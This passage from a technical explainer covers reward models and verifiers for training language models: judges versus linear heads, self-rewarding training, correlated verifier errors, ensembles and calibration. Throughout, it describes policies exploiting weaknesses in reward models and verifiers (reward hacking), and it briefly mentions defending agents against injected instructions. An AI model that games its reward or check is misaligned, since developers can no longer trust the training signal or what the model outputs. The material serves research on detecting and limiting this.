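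(The overall score also includes a sixth category, on questions with several equally good answers.)

Gemini scored 12 points higher than the linear head on maths, where working through the problem helps, but 18 points lower at spotting off-topic responses. A developer training a policy on maths might therefore prefer Gemini as the judge despite its lower overall score.

The later scores in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* don't change the order. On the same benchmark, Alibaba's general-purpose qwen-plus scored 77.2, a specialized 32-billion-parameter judge scored 73.4, and the 7-billion-parameter version of that judge scored 50.8. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, linear heads did better than judges across the paper's benchmarks, but judges gained more from added size. As of November 2026, Lambert still says judges tend to trail on tests of reward models. None of these results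 covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better judges.

Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a better policy. *RRC* (2026) reports that judges clearly outperformed linear heads at ranking responses. However, it also reports that earlier studies, which trained both on the same preference data, found only marginal gains when the judges supplied scores for reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training and use. A judge learns to pick the better of two responses, but developers then use the probability of its verdict token as a score, and the judge was never trained to make that score meaningful. The paper proposes building the reward from rankings.

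According to *GLM-5* (2026), linear-head models and other outcome reward models give consistent scores and train efficiently, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Judges are harder to exploit but noisier. Z.ai, GLM-5's developer, uses both, along with rule-based checks.

### What recent models use

For open-ended tasks, recent technical reports mostly describe judges, but their judges have quite different origins:

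| Policy | Source of the reward | Where the judge started |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Judge that compares two responses | Alibaba's Qwen3 235B |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Judge that compares two responses | Alibaba's Qwen3 235B |
| CompassMax-V3 | Judge that compares with a reference, frozen during policy training | Qwen3 8B, distilled from DeepSeek |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Judge that compares with a reference | The developer's own SFT model |
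| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Judge that compares two responses | The developer's own SFT model |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Judge that compares with a Gemma 4 response | A new version of the Nemotron 3 Ultra judge |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Judge that uses rubrics | The policy itself |

Nvidia changed judges between models, first using one built from another developer's model and then one built from Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly a smaller one. Reasoning judges reduced this, but many failures remained, so Nvidia made the judge larger and trained it on more data. Nvidia changed the judge's lineage and scale together, so its results don't show whether lineage mattered.

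Judges are also used for only part of the training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage uses rewards that a program or other verifier can check, and training on human preferences comes last. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all the gains to larger, more varied and more easily verified sets of tasks.

*Step 3.5 Flash* describes fixed rules that give zero reward to any response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, however well the judge rates it.

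### A policy that judges itself

In self-rewarding training, the policy generates several responses, judges them, and trains on its own verdicts. Any policy that follows instructions can already write a verdict, so this method doesn't need the new weights that a linear head would add.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the most prominent recent case, in which DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and had the policy network act as the judge, using rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning trains the network both to generate answers and to judge them. According to DeepSeek, the model's reasoning ability then carries over to its judgments, so the scores are robust and training needs only a small, varied set of human labels.

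The obvious danger is leniency, which ruined Dash and colleagues' unprotected model. DeepSeek's judge also trains on its judging, which discourages leniency if the training penalizes wrong verdicts. The human labels are essential even if there are few of them, because without some outside standard, training could make the judge more consistent with itself but not more accurate.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses self-judgment in a more limited way. It groups a software agent's attempts by outcome, and the judge compares only attempts within the same group. For example, the judge can reward a careful fix over a messy one when both pass the tests.

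### Two checks that make the same mistakes

Adding a second verifier helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each verifier accepts a share $p$ of the policy's wrong answers and their errors have correlation $\rho$, Gorbett and colleagues' formula for the share that both accept simplifies to

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.2$, this is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$. The last column below assumes that the policy is right 60% of the time and that neither verifier rejects a right answer.

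| Correlation | Wrong answers that both accept | Share of the first verifier's misses that the second also misses | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 20% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 93% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 100% | 88% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier catches 80% of wrong answers overall, but only 40% of those that got past the first.

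Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends the calculation to any number of checks. Each wrong answer has its own probability $\alpha$ of fooling a check, and the answers that survive several checks are mostly those with a high $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, the share of wrong answers that pass all $k$ checks is

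$$m_k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{a+j}{a+b+j}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

An average of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 correspond to $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$:

| Number of checks | Wrong answers that pass, if independent | Wrong answers that pass, at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 3.4% |

Ten correlated checks are barely better than two independent ones. If the verifiers always accept some errors, the benefit of adding checks also has a hard limit. For example, if a policy is right 60% of the time and the verifiers always accept the same 5% of its errors, no number of checks can raise the accuracy of accepted answers above 60/62, or 96.8%.

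Real verifiers also reject some right answers, and Han proves that extra checks can then make the accepted answers less accurate. This happens when answers that pass almost every check are rarer among the right answers than among the wrong ones. Han advises looking for a different kind of check, such as another model family or an outside source of evidence, before adding more of the same. The supporting experiments use synthetic data, so the size of the effect in a real system depends on the correlation there.

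### Reward model ensembles

Reward models in an ensemble score the same response, and the developer combines the scores. Suppose three models score one response 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all score another 0.6. The first response has the higher average, 0.63. Using the lowest score favours the second response, because one model gave the first only 0.1. A third method takes the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores.

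Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The models had the same base and training data and differed only in the random seeds used in fine-tuning. Using the lowest score in the ensemble, or penalizing disagreement among its models, nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N sampling. Both methods also reduced it in PPO, and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty.

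Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), compared this kind of ensemble with one whose members were also pretrained separately with different seeds. The separately pretrained ensemble generalized better, and both kinds outperformed a single reward model. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake, and taking the lowest score doesn't help when every score is too high.

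Varying the fine-tuning seed takes little compute, and even less with Ahmed and colleagues' shared network with several heads. Varying the pretraining seed means pretraining the model several times, which few developers could afford for a large model. The practical substitute is to use published models from different developers, whose pretraining differs in far more than the seed.

### Models from different developers

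Errors still overlap across developers. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Two verifiers that each accept 20% of wrong answers would both accept 14.7% of wrong answers if their errors had a correlation of 0.67, 12.5% at 0.53, and 4% if their errors were independent.

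Bugaud's models answered questions rather than verifying answers, so this is only an illustration. Some of the correlation comes from the questions, since most models get hard ones wrong regardless of origin.

By Bugaud's measure, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Five of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, so Bugaud tried combining the votes within each family first, then holding a vote among the families. This corrected about a quarter of the answers on which the best model had been outvoted. A refined version raised overall accuracy from 86.7% to 87.2% but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on questions about text in images, where the Qwen models were particularly good.

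Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured judges directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

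$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among sentence pairs on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the correlation fell to 0.06. Still, different pairs may be difficult for the judges than for people. On some ambiguous pairs, the judges may also have agreed on a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose.

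The result was similar on 1,000 comparisons from the original RewardBench, a task much closer to reward modeling. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best judge alone was right 95.5%. A developer could find the best judge by testing all nine on a few hundred labelled examples.

Using judges from different model families helped only a little. Correlations were higher within families than across them, by about 0.05 on the sentence task and about 0.11 on RewardBench. On the sentence task, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, so written reasoning did not make them more independent.

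### Exact answers, tests, proofs and people

Evidence from outside the models can break this pattern, because a program that runs a test contains no preferences learned from pretraining text. But each kind of check works only for a limited range of cases.

| Check | Where it applies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Questions with a known answer | Right answers in an unexpected form, and bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
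| Program test | Code, and actions that leave a record | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Proof checker | Proofs written in a formal language | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| New human labels | Any response that people can evaluate | Errors that people don't notice |

Program tests can cover more than code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes training an agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents it reads. Each instruction is to use a particular tool in a particular way, so a program can check the record of tool calls to see whether the agent obeyed, without having to judge what the agent wrote.

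A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. A proof written in ordinary mathematical language doesn't have this guarantee. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote proofs, assessments of the proofs, and assessments of those assessments. Later filtering checked the structure and length of this text, but not whether the proofs were valid. When one model writes all three, its assessments can miss the same errors it missed when writing the proofs.

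Programs that check exact answers also make mistakes. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had people label 5,556 answers to maths problems, most of which a small Qwen model had tried eight times each. A checker that required an exact text match agreed with people 76% of the time, and one that ignored differences in spacing and typesetting agreed 90%. A checker that compared numbers agreed 98% of the time but could handle only 31% of the answers. Xin balanced the sample across forms of answer and cases where the checkers agreed or disagreed, so these are not the rates in ordinary training.

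The checker's errors also tend to occur together. In the full set of about 25,000 groups, the correlation between errors within a group of eight answers was 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information on the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation reflects differences in difficulty between problems, but a checker that can't parse an answer written as an interval will also reject it every time. If it rejects all eight answers, GRPO gets no signal from them. If it accepts only those in another format, the policy learns to prefer that format even though all the answers are right.

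A language model can fill some of these gaps. In a test by the developers of Step 3.5 Flash, model-based verifiers for science and maths gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker. AgentOmnia's system sends an answer to a judge when the rule-based check fails to run. However, Xin cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that policies can exploit model-based verifiers during reinforcement learning. They also found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies get stronger and vary their formatting. A sensible division is to accept the answers that pass the rule-based checker and send only its rejections to the model.

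People also make correlated mistakes, but fewer than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sentence tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine judges. This makes human labels a useful check on a reward model even when a few people's labels are noisy.

### Calibrating a reward model with outside checks

Outside checks are often too slow or too narrow to supply every reward, but a modest number of them can show what a reward model's scores are worth. On maths problems with known answers, for example, a developer can score the current policy's responses and fit

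$$P(\text{correct}\mid s) = \sigma(cs + d)$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score and $c$ and $d$ are two numbers chosen to match the checked answers. If $c = 2$ and $d = -1$, a score of 1.5 corresponds to an 88% chance of being correct, and the developer can set a threshold accordingly. If answers with the same score are right 95% of the time on algebra and 60% on geometry, the scores aren't comparable across topics and a single threshold won't work.

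Checked answers can also show how much a second verifier would add. Suppose two verifiers judge the same 200 wrong answers from the policy. Each accepts 40, including 24 that both accept. The false acceptance rate is 20% for each verifier and 12% for both together, so the correlation between their false acceptances is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. Han stresses that the errors must come from the policy itself, not from other models. If a single verifier's verdicts vary between runs, running it twice on each error gives the same kind of estimate.

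For open-ended responses, the developer can check the reward model against new human comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two responses' scores differ by 1 point, people should prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Suppose the latest policy's responses score 1 point above the SFT model's in each comparison, but people prefer them only 55% of the time. A 55% preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.2 points, so about four-fifths of the apparent gain isn't real. With 400 comparisons on different prompts, the standard error of the 55% figure is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a problem this large.

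The developer has to repeat the calibration as the policy changes. The calibration applies only to the kind of task that supplied the checks. A reward model whose scores match the answer key on maths problems could still overrate confident medical advice, and only labels from people qualified to assess that advice would reveal the error.
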